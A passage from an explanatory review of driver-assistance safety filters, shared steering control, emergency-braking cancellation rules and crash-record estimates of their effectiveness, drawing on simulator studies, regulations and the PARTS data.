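Filters also depend on accurate knowledge of the car and the road surface. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a filter that takes the friction coefficient as an input, then tested it in simulation with incorrect values. On a surface with a coefficient of 0.92, errors of about 0.1 did no harm. When the assumed coefficient was 0.2 too low or too high, the car left its corridor in 40% and 43% of trials, respectively. With an error of 0.3, it did so in roughly 90%.

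Assuming too little grip is not a safe default, because a correction designed for a slippery road can take the car off a dry one. On slippery surfaces, however, underestimating grip is safer than overestimating it. When the true friction coefficient was 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to failure in 73% of trials, compared with 17% when assuming 0.52.

### The study with 83 drivers

In the study described in the first section, Oh and colleagues compared the two filters with each other and with unassisted driving. Two groups of 29 people each drove with one of the filters, and 25 people drove without one. The results here come from the second of the three sessions, the only one in which anyone was assisted. The final session tested whether drivers had come to rely on the filter.

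Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a BMW racing car around a simulation of the Silverstone circuit. They shared the track with a less powerful Mazda, chosen to encourage overtaking. Leaving the track or hitting the other car reset the participant's car to a standstill. Both filters estimated danger with the same learned $Q$ but differed in how they intervened.

The table summarises the results for the human-centred filter. "Better" and "worse" mean that the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

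| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Off-track incidents per minute | Better | No significant difference |
| Collisions per minute near an opponent | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures per minute | Better | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Better |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Better |
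| Satisfaction | Better | Better |
| Lap time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The strongest evidence that the filter helps is how well drivers stayed on the track. Drivers in the human-centred group had almost no failures of any kind. They and the unassisted group started with similar experience and drove for the same time, so practice cannot explain the difference.

Some of the benefit may have come from the on-screen arrows, which showed drivers what to do. Whenever a filter intervened, the arrows showed how it was changing the steering and pedals, in proportion to the size of the change. The unassisted group had no interventions and so saw no arrows, although all participants saw coloured markings on the track that suggested where to accelerate and brake. A fourth group that saw the arrows while keeping full control would separate the effect of the arrows from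 that of the interventions.

The missing arrows may also have weakened the placebo control. Everyone had heard that they might receive AI assistance, but after several minutes without a visible correction, people in the unassisted group may have realized that they had none.

Collisions fell with the human-centred filter, but not significantly. Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had not trained the filter to account for the opponent's worst-case behaviour, and participants often tried to overtake in odd places, got past without contact and then ran off the track at excessive speed. These attempts were counted as off-track incidents rather than collisions, so the collision count for unassisted drivers may be too low.

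#### How the filters intervened

The human-centred filter was active for 30.3% of the session and the last-resort filter for 19.7%. The average intervention size was 0.184 for the human-centred filter and 0.305 for the last-resort filter. If these averages include the moments without any intervention, as the distributions published with them do, the average size while a filter was active was about 0.61 and 1.55. (Steering, throttle and brake are separate controls here, so these sizes are not on the same scale as Dream2Assist's.)

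Drivers seemed to prefer frequent small corrections to rarer large ones. Those with the human-centred filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter. In the last-resort group, the sense of control fell from the first session to the second. The car also moved more smoothly with the human-centred filter, as measured by *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. The simulator's seat did not move, so the researchers asked drivers whether the drive felt smooth instead of whether it was comfortable.

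Oh and colleagues conclude that the human-centred filter does not compromise drivers' sense of control or comfort compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. The unassisted group had the highest average scores for both, and the conclusion rests on the differences not being statistically significant. A simple comparison of groups of 29 and 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so a moderate loss of control could easily have gone undetected. The same limitation applies to the conclusion that the filter is at least as robust as the last-resort one.

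Some ratings of the assistant itself are harder to interpret. The human-centred filter scored significantly higher for trustworthiness and competence than the assistance in the unassisted group, but drivers in that group were rating an assistant that did not exist. They also gave this nonexistent assistant higher predictability ratings than the last-resort filter received from its own drivers. Each quality had one positively and one negatively worded question, and answers to the two predictability questions barely agreed. Their consistency score (*Cronbach's alpha*) was 0.175, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

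Lap times improved more in the groups with a filter, and only the human-centred group averaged less than three minutes, but the differences were not significant. Drivers also had to restart from a standstill after each failure, so those who stayed on the track would have had faster laps even if the filter did not help them drive faster.

The researchers chose $\gamma = 0.7$ after a preliminary trial among themselves. They later tested ten versions of the filter, replacing the human drivers with a program trained to overtake. As $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 0.9, the drive became smoother but the filter changed the inputs more. A score that weighted input changes, control smoothness and jerk equally was best at 0.7. Someone who cared mainly about keeping control would want a lower $\gamma$.

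### Acting only when every goal agrees

A system can go beyond preventing failure without guessing the driver's goal, provided that it acts only where the goal makes no difference. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) introduces *interventional diffusion assistance* (IDA), which compares the user's action with one suggested by a copilot, a diffusion model trained on expert demonstrations from which the researchers had removed the goals. It then scores the comparison over the set $G$ of possible goals:

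$$A = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big(Q_g(a_{\text{copilot}}) - Q_g(a_{\text{user}})\big)$$

$Q_g$ here is the ordinary kind, the expected return for someone pursuing goal $g$. The copilot's action replaces the user's only if $A = 1$, which means that it has the higher expected return for every goal. In this invented racing example, the copilot suggests braking both times:

| Driver's action | Return if overtaking: driver, copilot | Return if staying behind: driver, copilot | A | Result |
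|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle into a hairpin | 2, 6 | 1, 8 | 1 | Copilot acts |
| Pulling out to pass | 10, 3 | 2, 8 | 0 | Driver's action stands |

Eight people tested IDA by playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person attempted 90 landings in each of three conditions without knowing which condition they were in. Without assistance, they landed successfully in 14.0% of trials and crashed in 85.8%. Success rose to 68.2% with a copilot that adjusted every action, based on the method from *To the Noise and Back*, and to 91.7% with IDA.

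The always-on copilot crashed in 3.6% of trials, compared with 8.2% for IDA, but it also prevented any landing in 13.8% and landed the craft outside the flags in another 14.4%. It did not know which landing site the player wanted, so its constant adjustments could work against the player. IDA let the player choose where to land because it intervened only when its action was better for every possible site, which ruled out steering toward one site over another.

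The rule suits the game well. Players want to land upright and at low speed wherever they are heading, and most of these players needed help with that. A racing driver who goes into a bend too fast needs similar help. Close to an opponent, however, overtaking and staying behind often call for different actions, and IDA would then leave the driver alone. Any goal on the list can also block a correction, so adding an unlikely one can only reduce help. The researchers suggest removing improbable goals or giving them less weight, which would require some inference of intent again.

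The paper proves that IDA does not make a near-perfect user worse, and that with a very poor user it does at least as well as the copilot alone. The general bound for users in between is looser, and subtracts a penalty that grows with how often the copilot steps in and how much its actions differ from the user's.

$Q_g$ gives the return from an action if an expert takes over afterwards, but in practice control goes back to the user. The copilot might therefore put the car on a line through a bend that an expert could hold but a novice could not. A safety filter similarly assumes that the safest actions will follow, but it can ensure this by intervening again.

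### Help that a filter cannot give

A driver may want to overtake and have room to do so, but hang back out of caution. Every action the driver takes is safe, so a filter never intervenes, and the driver finishes the race behind the opponent. Dream2Assist is designed to help in this case, though its results are mixed. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their filter responds only to immediate threats and is not designed to improve performance.

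A filter that makes the smallest possible correction can also block an overtake. Suppose a driver is closing fast on a slower car and has started to pull out. Two corrections would prevent a collision: reducing the pedal command by 0.4, which keeps the car behind, or adding 0.5 of steering, which takes it past. The filter brakes because 0.4 is less than 0.5, but the driver wanted to pass and would have preferred the larger change. *FAITH* makes the general point that minimising the change to each action does not maximise success at the task.

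The outcome also depends on how the designer weighs steering against the pedals. If steering changes count for half as much, the steering correction has a size of 0.25 and the filter helps the driver pass. Sahin and colleagues divide each control by how far the car can change it, which is sensible engineering but doesn't reflect which correction the driver would mind least. Any weighting implies a view about whether drivers would rather slow down or change course.

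### Choosing what counts as failure

The failure set also contains assumptions about what drivers want. Oh and colleagues count leaving the track as a failure in the same way as hitting another car, and measure both in distance. This suits a driver trying to finish a clean lap, but not one who would put two wheels on the grass to avoid a crash. On a road, a driver may steer onto the verge for the same reason, or stop there because the engine is smoking.

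How the filter treats other cars matters even more for overtaking. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues' later filter prepares for the worst disturbance within set limits:

$$V(x) = \min\{\,g(x),\; \max_u \min_d V(f(x,u,d))\,\}$$

where $d$ is the disturbance. On a simulated four-legged robot facing disturbances trained to make it fail, this filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials. A last-resort filter managed 38%, and the robot without a filter 16%.

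In racing, the same caution would rule out overtaking. An opponent alongside could swerve into the car at any moment, so a filter that prepared for this would never let the driver get alongside. Oh and colleagues therefore treated the opponent as part of the surroundings. They accepted a greater risk of collision because they assumed that racing drivers want to overtake. A designer might reasonably choose the more cautious filter for a learner on a public road.

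A failure set can also leave out things drivers care about. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the human drivers in recordings of a real roundabout with programs whose actions passed through a safety filter. In one scene, the human driver stops and waits three seconds for another vehicle, but the program drives into the gap because the filter allows any entry it calculates to be safe and has no right-of-way rule. Such a filter would not help a driver give way, though failing to do so might alarm other people or break the law.

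Sahin and colleagues' filter shows what happens when the driver's aim conflicts directly with the failure set. They installed it in a full-size electric car on a closed test area and told a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor. The car reached almost 21 metres per second and came close to the limit of its grip, and it stayed within the corridor in every session. (The filter tracks the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could still cross the line.)

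To achieve this, the filter changed 84.1% of the driver's commands while the car was moving. When it intervened near the edge, it steered in the same direction as the driver only 12% to 37% of the time. This would protect a driver who had misjudged the bend very well. But the filter would have opposed a driver leaving the corridor to avoid a child just as strongly, unless the designer had included the child in the failure set and the sensors had detected them. A designer could let drivers overrule the filter by pushing hard against it, but a panicking driver may also push hard.

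## Combining the driver's and the system's inputs at the wheel and pedals

Whether a driver can override an assistant depends on how the car combines their inputs. The system can turn the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so the driver feels the push and can resist it. It can also briefly disconnect the wheel from the tyres and steer alone. In emergency braking, the system usually brakes until the driver does something that the manufacturer treats as an instruction to stop braking.

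### Steering that the driver can feel

In *haptic shared control*, an electric motor applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver can relax their grip to go along with the motor or tighten it to resist. The two torques together turn the wheel, and the tyres follow. Dream2Assist instead adds its commands to the driver's in software, so a driver would notice the assistant's contribution only from how the car moved.

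Automation can override the driver even when the steering wheel is connected. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system for teaching racing skills that adds the driver's and the automation's torques at the wheel and has an adjustable assistance level. At level 100, the motor also cancels whatever torque the driver applies, so the automation has full control while the driver's hands are on the wheel.

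Disconnecting the driver requires *steer-by-wire*, in which sensors and motors replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres. The car can then ignore the driver's steering during an emergency manoeuvre. This has some appeal because startled drivers tend to resist a sudden turn of the wheel, but it also prevents them from correcting the car if it steers the wrong way.

When a driver presses the accelerator during automatic braking, software determines whether to treat this as a command to release the brakes. The press usually does not physically oppose the brakes, whereas a driver's hands on the wheel do push against the steering motor.

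### How stiffness settles a conflict

*Impedance* here means how stiffly the system holds its course when something pushes it away. If the system wants the steering wheel at angle $\theta_s$ and the wheel is at $\theta$, the motor applies a torque of

$$\tau_s = K_s(\theta_s - \theta)$$

where $K_s$ is the stiffness. (A full account of impedance would include damping and inertia.) Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, compared a soft system, with a stiffness of 5.96 newton metres per radian, and a stiff one, with 18.46. To hold the wheel half a radian (about 29 degrees) away from where the system wants it, a driver needs about 3 newton metres against the soft system and 9.2 against the stiff one. ANCAP's limit for lane systems, at 3.5, is much closer to the first figure.

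The driver's arms also act roughly like a spring. Suppose they pull the wheel towards $\theta_d$ with stiffness $K_d$, while the tyres pull it back to the centre with stiffness $K_r$. The wheel settles at

$$\theta = \frac{K_s\theta_s + K_d\theta_d}{K_s + K_d + K_r}$$

This is a weighted average, like the policy blending described earlier, but the driver can increase the weight of their own input at any moment by tensing their arms. The table shows how much of the system's intended turn the car makes when the driver tries to keep the wheel straight. It uses a tyre stiffness of 1.98, from Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator, and invented values for the driver.

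| Driver's stiffness (N·m per radian) | Soft system | Stiff system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hands off) | 75% | 90% |
| 6 (light grip) | 43% | 70% |
| 20 (tense grip) | 21% | 46% |

A tense driver reduces the soft system's swerve to a fifth of its intended size, which may not be enough to avoid a pedestrian. A real controller would command a larger steering angle as the car fell short of its planned path, but in an emergency it has little time to do so.

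### The emergency-steering experiment

Bhardwaj and colleagues put 48 people aged 20 to 30 in a driving simulator at a constant 60 km/h. A pedestrian, deer or vehicle would come in from the right and stop in the driver's lane about one second ahead, and the automation would steer left around it. The researchers randomly assigned 16 people to each of three arrangements: a decoupled wheel, a stiff coupled system and a soft coupled system. The decoupled wheel still moved in the driver's hands during an intervention, but turning it did not affect the car.

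Each person met eight obstacles with the automation working, which makes 128 encounters per group. In the final trial, the automation failed unexpectedly. For half of each group, it stayed idle when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle to avoid, so each failure figure comes from only eight people.

| Collisions when the automation... | Decoupled | Stiff coupled | Soft coupled |
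|---|---|---|---|
| worked as intended | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| stayed idle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| steered into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation worked, drivers with less influence had fewer collisions, and the differences between all three groups were statistically significant. However, the analysis did not account for each driver having eight encounters. The soft system's 29 collisions are unlikely to be due to chance, but one or two unusually stubborn drivers could explain the stiff system's six.

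The order reversed in the false swerves, where the soft group did significantly better than the other two. Drivers in the decoupled group had no way to prevent the crash, whereas those with the stiff system could have overpowered the motor. They reported that they had recognised the failure but found it difficult to do so in time.

The differences in the idle trials were not significant (p = 0.147). Distinguishing a 50% collision rate from a 25% one takes about 55 people per group, according to the sample-size formula in the section on testing Dream2Assist. Each person can be surprised only once.

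The idle trials also don't measure the effect of the motor's strength, because the motor was not guiding the wheel, so drivers in the stiff and soft groups had the same steering at that moment. If the difference between four collisions and two is real, it must come from what drivers had learned to expect in the earlier trials. Drivers in the decoupled group said they had relied on the automation, and they reacted very late or not at all.

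Decoupling was less of a drawback than the researchers expected in another respect. After a successful manoeuvre, drivers with the decoupled wheel took about as long as the others to resume control. Their cars swung out an average of 3.70 metres, compared with about 4.1 metres in the coupled groups. Some cars with the stiff system went beyond the edge of the road, perhaps because drivers resisted the motor at first and then stopped resisting when they saw the obstacle.

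#### The missing unassisted group

No participant drove the whole experiment without automation. The idle trials are the closest substitute, but a poor one, because the researchers had told participants that the automation would always help, and it had just done so eight times. Even so, the soft group hit 25% of obstacles when the system was idle and 23% when it worked. The 25% is two collisions in eight, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, so the soft system may have helped a great deal or not at all.

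An earlier experiment by Mulder and Abbink (2011), which *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises, did include manual driving. With 1.4 seconds to contact, drivers hit 15.2% of obstacles with haptic shared control and 21.2% without it. Haptic shared control thus reduced collisions by more than a quarter, although drivers avoided most obstacles even without it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also let neither the driver nor the automation control speed. At 60 km/h, a car braking immediately at 8 metres per second squared would stop in about 17 metres, roughly the distance at which the automation began to steer. A real car could brake as well as steer, so these collision rates are useful for comparing steering arrangements but not for predicting crashes on the road.

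### Correct help against missing or wrong help

The choice between a decoupled wheel and a soft coupled one depends on how often the system fails. Suppose the rates in the table are exact and the automation misses a share $m$ of obstacles. The two arrangements then have the same collision rate when

$$0.75m = 0.227(1-m) + 0.25m$$

which gives $m \approx 0.31$. The decoupled system could miss almost a third of obstacles and still do no worse, because its perfect record on the others makes up for its drivers' poor recovery. The estimate is rough, since the idle rates come from so few people.

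A similar calculation for swerves puts the break-even point at about a quarter of interventions being false. Staying below that share may be hard, because emergencies are rare and a false swerve could happen at any time. If a car meets a genuine emergency every 100,000 kilometres and swerves falsely every 200,000, a third of its interventions are false. However, the experiment may overstate the harm of false swerves, because they always met oncoming traffic, and real roads are often empty.

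Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the system stiff when it is confident and soft when it is not. This is a physical version of the confidence-based blending described earlier. It would help with failures the system can detect, but a system that confidently mistook a shadow for a pedestrian would be stiffest when the driver needed to overpower it.

### Newer tests in simulators and cars

The overtaking study by George and colleagues compared haptic shared control with *traded control*, in which the automation gives up control when the driver steers. A driver torque above a very low threshold, 0.2 newton metres, reduced the automation's authority to zero. Its authority began to return only after the torque had stayed below this threshold for more than a second.

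When the automation steered towards a motorcyclist, drivers using haptic shared control reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner, used less peak torque and kept slightly more time between themselves and a collision. This supports keeping the driver involved, since everyone faced the same fault and knew that faults might occur. But the researchers detected reactions by conflicting torque in one mode and by the automation's loss of authority in the other, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time, the largest of the three.

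Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, contrary to what George and colleagues expected. A designer who relied only on drivers' ratings could therefore choose the arrangement in which drivers react more slowly.

The real-vehicle system in *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* varies its authority instead of keeping a fixed stiffness. A driver monitor triggers switches between ordinary power steering, shared control and full automation. In principle, this gives strong help to a driver who is looking at a phone without making the wheel heavy for one who is paying attention, but an error in driver monitoring can also change who controls the car.

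Some production cars already share steering in one of these ways, but their owners often don't know which. AutoSens' *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2026), a conference presentation, reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with Level 2 systems. At the time, lane centring from Ford and Nissan stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not. Most owners believed theirs stayed on. An owner who wrongly believes this might steer around a pothole, relax their grip and expect the car to keep following the lane.

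### How production cars read intent

Much of the assistance in production cars uses fixed rules rather than a probability for each goal. For example, the turn signal cancels a lane-keeping correction. During emergency braking, firm steering or a hard press on the accelerator suggests the driver has seen the danger and wants to deal with it another way.

BEA-TT's *Rapport d’enquête technique sur l’accident d’un véhicule électrique* (2024), a crash report by France's land transport accident investigators, gives the thresholds for a Tesla Model 3. Any of these actions cancels automatic emergency braking:

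- turning the steering wheel faster than 200 degrees per second, or more than 50 degrees from its position when the braking began
- pressing the accelerator beyond 90% of its travel, or more than 50% beyond its position when the braking began
- releasing the brake pedal half a second or more after the braking began

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any positive action can serve if it "indicates that the driver is aware of the emergency situation", such as operating the indicator or pressing the accelerator to the floor (*kick-down*). Each manufacturer chooses which actions its system accepts and gives the approval authority a list of them.

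The regulation is much stricter about switching the system off. This must take at least two deliberate actions and be impossible above 10 km/h, and the system must come back on the next time the driver starts the car. A driver going too fast to switch the system off can therefore still cancel its braking with a single stamp on the accelerator.

The EUR-Lex text of UN Regulation 131, which covers lorries and buses, similarly refers to a "conscious action" such as steering or kick-down. An Indian standard from ICAT (2026) repeats that wording for emergency braking based on Regulation 152. Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's main safety law for new cars, requires that drivers can override emergency lane keeping and exceed the speed that a speed assistant suggests.

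Drivers using speed assistance usually press the accelerator out of personal preference. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, lent cars to 17 Porsche employees who commuted with a system that controlled speed using maps, road signs and the car ahead. The researchers recorded 3,335 interventions over 4,334 kilometres, or one every 1.3 kilometres. Drivers most often intervened to correct the system to suit their preferences, for example by going faster through a bend. All 17 agreed they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less.

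When the driver presses the accelerator in ordinary driving, a system that treats this as a request for more speed will nearly always be right, and a mistake is easy to reverse. During emergency braking, the same press could mean that the driver has seen the danger, has misunderstood what the car is doing, or meant to press the brake.

The US standard FMVSS 127 will require automatic emergency braking, pedestrian detection and forward collision warning on all new light vehicles (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and brake automatically at up to 90 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). These targets specify how well the system must brake, but not which driver actions should cancel the braking.

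Carmakers were due to comply with the US automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029. In late November 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, announced a two-year delay (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, describes the move to September 2031 as a proposal, and Harris and colleagues had noted in April that the 2029 deadline stands until the regulator adopts a change.

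### When the car misreads the driver

When a lane system misclassifies an unsignalled swerve around a pothole as drifting, the driver has to turn the wheel harder to complete the manoeuvre. Deliberate lane changes can require extra effort too. In an experiment by Tsoi and colleagues (2010), which *Buzz Buzz* summarises, haptic guidance improved lane keeping but increased the steering torque at the start of a lane change.

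Limiting the system's torque also reduces the harm from this kind of error, because an attentive driver can still steer around the pothole.

Cancelled braking has no such built-in limit, because the car then responds to the accelerator. BEA-TT's report describes a case in Paris in December 2021, when an off-duty taxi driver was driving his Tesla manually along a street with a 30 km/h limit and the car braked sharply, probably for no reason. He probably mistook this for the regenerative braking that slows an electric car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and he pressed the accelerator hard to keep moving. That cancelled the emergency braking, and the car accelerated for about 20 seconds, with the pedal fully pressed for most of that time. The driver was panicking and apparently didn't realise his foot was on the wrong pedal. The car hit and killed a cyclist at 118 km/h, then hit street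 furniture at 140 km/h and injured about 20 people.

Under the rule, a hard press counts as a sign of awareness, but this driver did not know that emergency braking had begun. The warning came at the same time as the braking, and only one person in the car, a passenger, heard it. BEA-TT points out that people need about a second to detect a danger, identify it, decide what to do and act, so emergency braking will often start before the driver understands the situation.

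BEA-TT recommends that Tesla stop allowing the accelerator to cancel emergency braking. If the system is right, the obstacle is only a fraction of a second away, and accelerating is unlikely to avoid it. Steering or braking makes more sense as a way to take over. BEA-TT's recommendation for Regulation 152 goes further than this argument supports, as it would remove the driver's ability to interrupt emergency braking. That could prevent a driver from swerving effectively around an obstacle, since hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for turning.

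OICA, the carmakers' international association, objected when France raised the crash with UN regulators. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records OICA's reply that the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. OICA also questioned whether the regulation was the main cause of a crash at such a speed. France also mentioned hundreds of reports to its market surveillance authority. A driver whose car brakes unnecessarily on a motorway has good reason to want a quick way to stop the braking, especially with a lorry close behind.

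How much weight to give each side depends partly on how often the braking is false. Suppose that drivers press the accelerator hard in 40% of false activations and, through panic or confusion, in 2% of genuine ones:

| In 1,000 activations | Presses during false braking | Presses during genuine braking | Share of cancellations that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false, 900 genuine | 40 | 18 | 31% |
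| 10 false, 990 genuine | 4 | about 20 | 83% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the same rule can become less sensible as the system improves. As false braking goes from common to rare, hard presses go from mostly correcting it to mostly releasing the brakes in front of a real obstacle. A manufacturer that reduces false braking should therefore also reconsider its cancellation threshold.

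Driver input has prevented automatic braking in real crashes. The Finnish Crash Data Institute's *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026) examined 75 crashes from 2018 to 2023. The driver's own actions had prevented automatic braking in eight of them, and the system had started to brake in only two. These figures don't show how often driver input does harm by preventing braking, because the sample leaves out every crash that braking prevented or made survivable, and some of the eight drivers may have been reasonably trying to steer clear.

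A designer can make the car obey the accelerator only partly. For example, the car could release the brakes after a hard press but limit acceleration for the next few seconds. In Paris, that would have let the driver roll on after the false braking and given him time to notice his mistake. The limit would occasionally hinder someone who needed to accelerate out of danger, so drivers could remove it by steering away or by lifting off the pedal and pressing it again.

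Another UN rule, Regulation 175 on acceleration control for pedal error, already treats a hard press on the accelerator as a possible mistake, so the same foot movement can count as awareness under one regulation and as an error under the other. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. In September 2025 Germany proposed work on emergency braking in the context of pedal-error control, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025).

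A new UN working group on emergency braking first met in April 2026 and is due to deliver a revised text of Regulation 152 by September 2028. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026) lists the group's tasks, which include pedestrians at night, higher speeds and the feasibility of avoiding false activation, but not cancellation by the driver.

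## Judging systems on the road from crash records

A simulator study can show that a safety filter keeps drivers on the track, but not how many crashes a production system prevents in ordinary driving. Police crash records are better evidence for that, because they identify each car, and carmakers can look up which equipment it left the factory with. But the records contain only drives that ended in a crash. If cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) appear in fewer rear-end crashes, there may be fewer such cars, or their owners may drive less.

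### Quasi-induced exposure

Ideally, researchers would compare crashes per mile, but they rarely know how far each car has travelled. Instead, they often use *quasi-induced exposure*, in which the number of crashes of a second type substitutes for mileage. For AEB, the relevant crashes are those in which the car runs into the vehicle ahead, and the control crashes are those in which the car is hit from behind. AEB responds to what is ahead of the car, so it should not affect the control crashes much, while a car that spends more time in traffic should have more of them.

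In this invented example, each group of cars has 200 control crashes:

| | Cars with AEB | Cars without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead (relevant) | 100 | 200 |
| Hit from behind (control) | 200 | 200 |
| Relevant crashes per control crash | 0.5 | 1 |

The estimated reduction is one minus the ratio of the two bottom figures:

$$1 - \frac{100/200}{200/200} = 0.5$$

So AEB appears to prevent half of the relevant crashes. If twice as many equipped cars were on the road, both counts in their column would double and this estimate would stay the same.

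The method assumes that cars with and without the system have control crashes at the same rate per mile. This assumption fails if the system changes that rate. Suppose AEB brakes so sharply that equipped cars get hit from behind 10% more often. Their control crashes rise from 200 to 220. These extra crashes raise the estimated reduction to about 55%, although AEB is preventing no more crashes than before.

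Careful people may be more likely to buy AEB, and the control crash doesn't correct for that either. A careful driver keeps a longer gap and so runs into fewer cars, but has less control over whether someone hits them from behind. Researchers use regression to adjust for differences they can measure, such as the driver's age, but police don't record how cautious someone usually is.

### The PARTS results

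The largest studies of this kind come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US regulator NHTSA. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs PARTS. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a PARTS study, used equipment records from nine carmakers, covering 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Linking these records to police reports from 16 states identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

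The table gives the estimated reduction in relevant crashes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals account for chance, but not for a poorly chosen type of control crash or a missing adjustment.

| System | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
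| Lane departure warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

For pedestrian AEB, the relevant crashes are those in which the front of the car hits a pedestrian, a cyclist, or someone on a scooter or in a wheelchair. The "all crashes" column covers only those with at least a possible injury, because people often don't report the others. For the lane systems, the relevant crashes are those in which a single vehicle leaves the road. PARTS left out sideswipes because the records don't show which car left its lane.

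Each lane package is compared with cars that have no lane system, so the 5.3% is the combined effect of warning and steering, not what the steering adds to the warning. Every car with AEB also had forward collision warning, so some of the 49.1% comes from drivers who braked when they heard the alert. MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2023) summarises an earlier PARTS study that put the effect of the warning alone at 16%.

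AEB reduced injury crashes by more than it reduced crashes overall. The two figures imply that a rear-end crash that still happened was about 12% less likely to cause a moderate or worse injury if the striking car had AEB. This could be because AEB slows the car before impact, or because the crashes it prevents tend to be the more harmful ones. The PARTS data can't separate these explanations, because a crash that AEB reduced to minor damage is missing from the injury count, just as a prevented crash is.

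The smaller reduction in fatal and serious crashes is less encouraging. PARTS suggests that many of these crashes involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle.

The estimated effect of AEB on all crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023, but the later figure relies on an extra assumption. So few cars from model year 2020 onwards lack AEB that PARTS had no adequate comparison group for them. Newer cars crash less even without AEB, so PARTS measured that trend among unequipped cars from model years 2015 to 2019, assumed it continued in a straight line, and subtracted it. If the trend has slowed since then, PARTS subtracted too much and the estimate is too low; if it has sped up, the estimate is too high.

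Buyers cannot use these figures to choose between makes. Carmakers take part on condition that the results do not identify them, so the figures average good and bad systems together.

### How much the adjustments matter

A later report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), gives the share of crashed cars that had each system. These shares let us calculate the reduction before any adjustment and compare it with the adjusted estimates from 2025. The comparison is rough because the two reports use somewhat different samples.

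| System | Share equipped, relevant crashes | Share equipped, control crashes | Unadjusted reduction | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 20.8% | 37.9% | 57% | 49.1% |
| Pedestrian AEB | 25.2% | 32.2% | 29% | 8.5% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 9.5% | 14.9% | 40% | 4.4% |

The adjustments remove about a seventh of the apparent effect of AEB and nearly all of the apparent effect of the lane systems. Cars with lane centring leave the road much less often, but apparently for other reasons, such as being newer or having different drivers. Drivers aged 14 to 24, for example, make up 27.5% of those in road departures but 11.7% of those in control crashes.

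This makes the lane estimates much more fragile than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. If the regression failed to account for even a small part of the difference between the two groups of cars, the true effect could be twice as large, or zero. The same mistake would hardly matter for the AEB estimate.

### Checking the control crash against mileage

PARTS tested the control crash directly for some cars in *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Each of the nine carmakers provided odometer readings for one small SUV model and one pickup truck model. The readings covered 8.6 million vehicles and came from dealer visits or the cars' own data connections.

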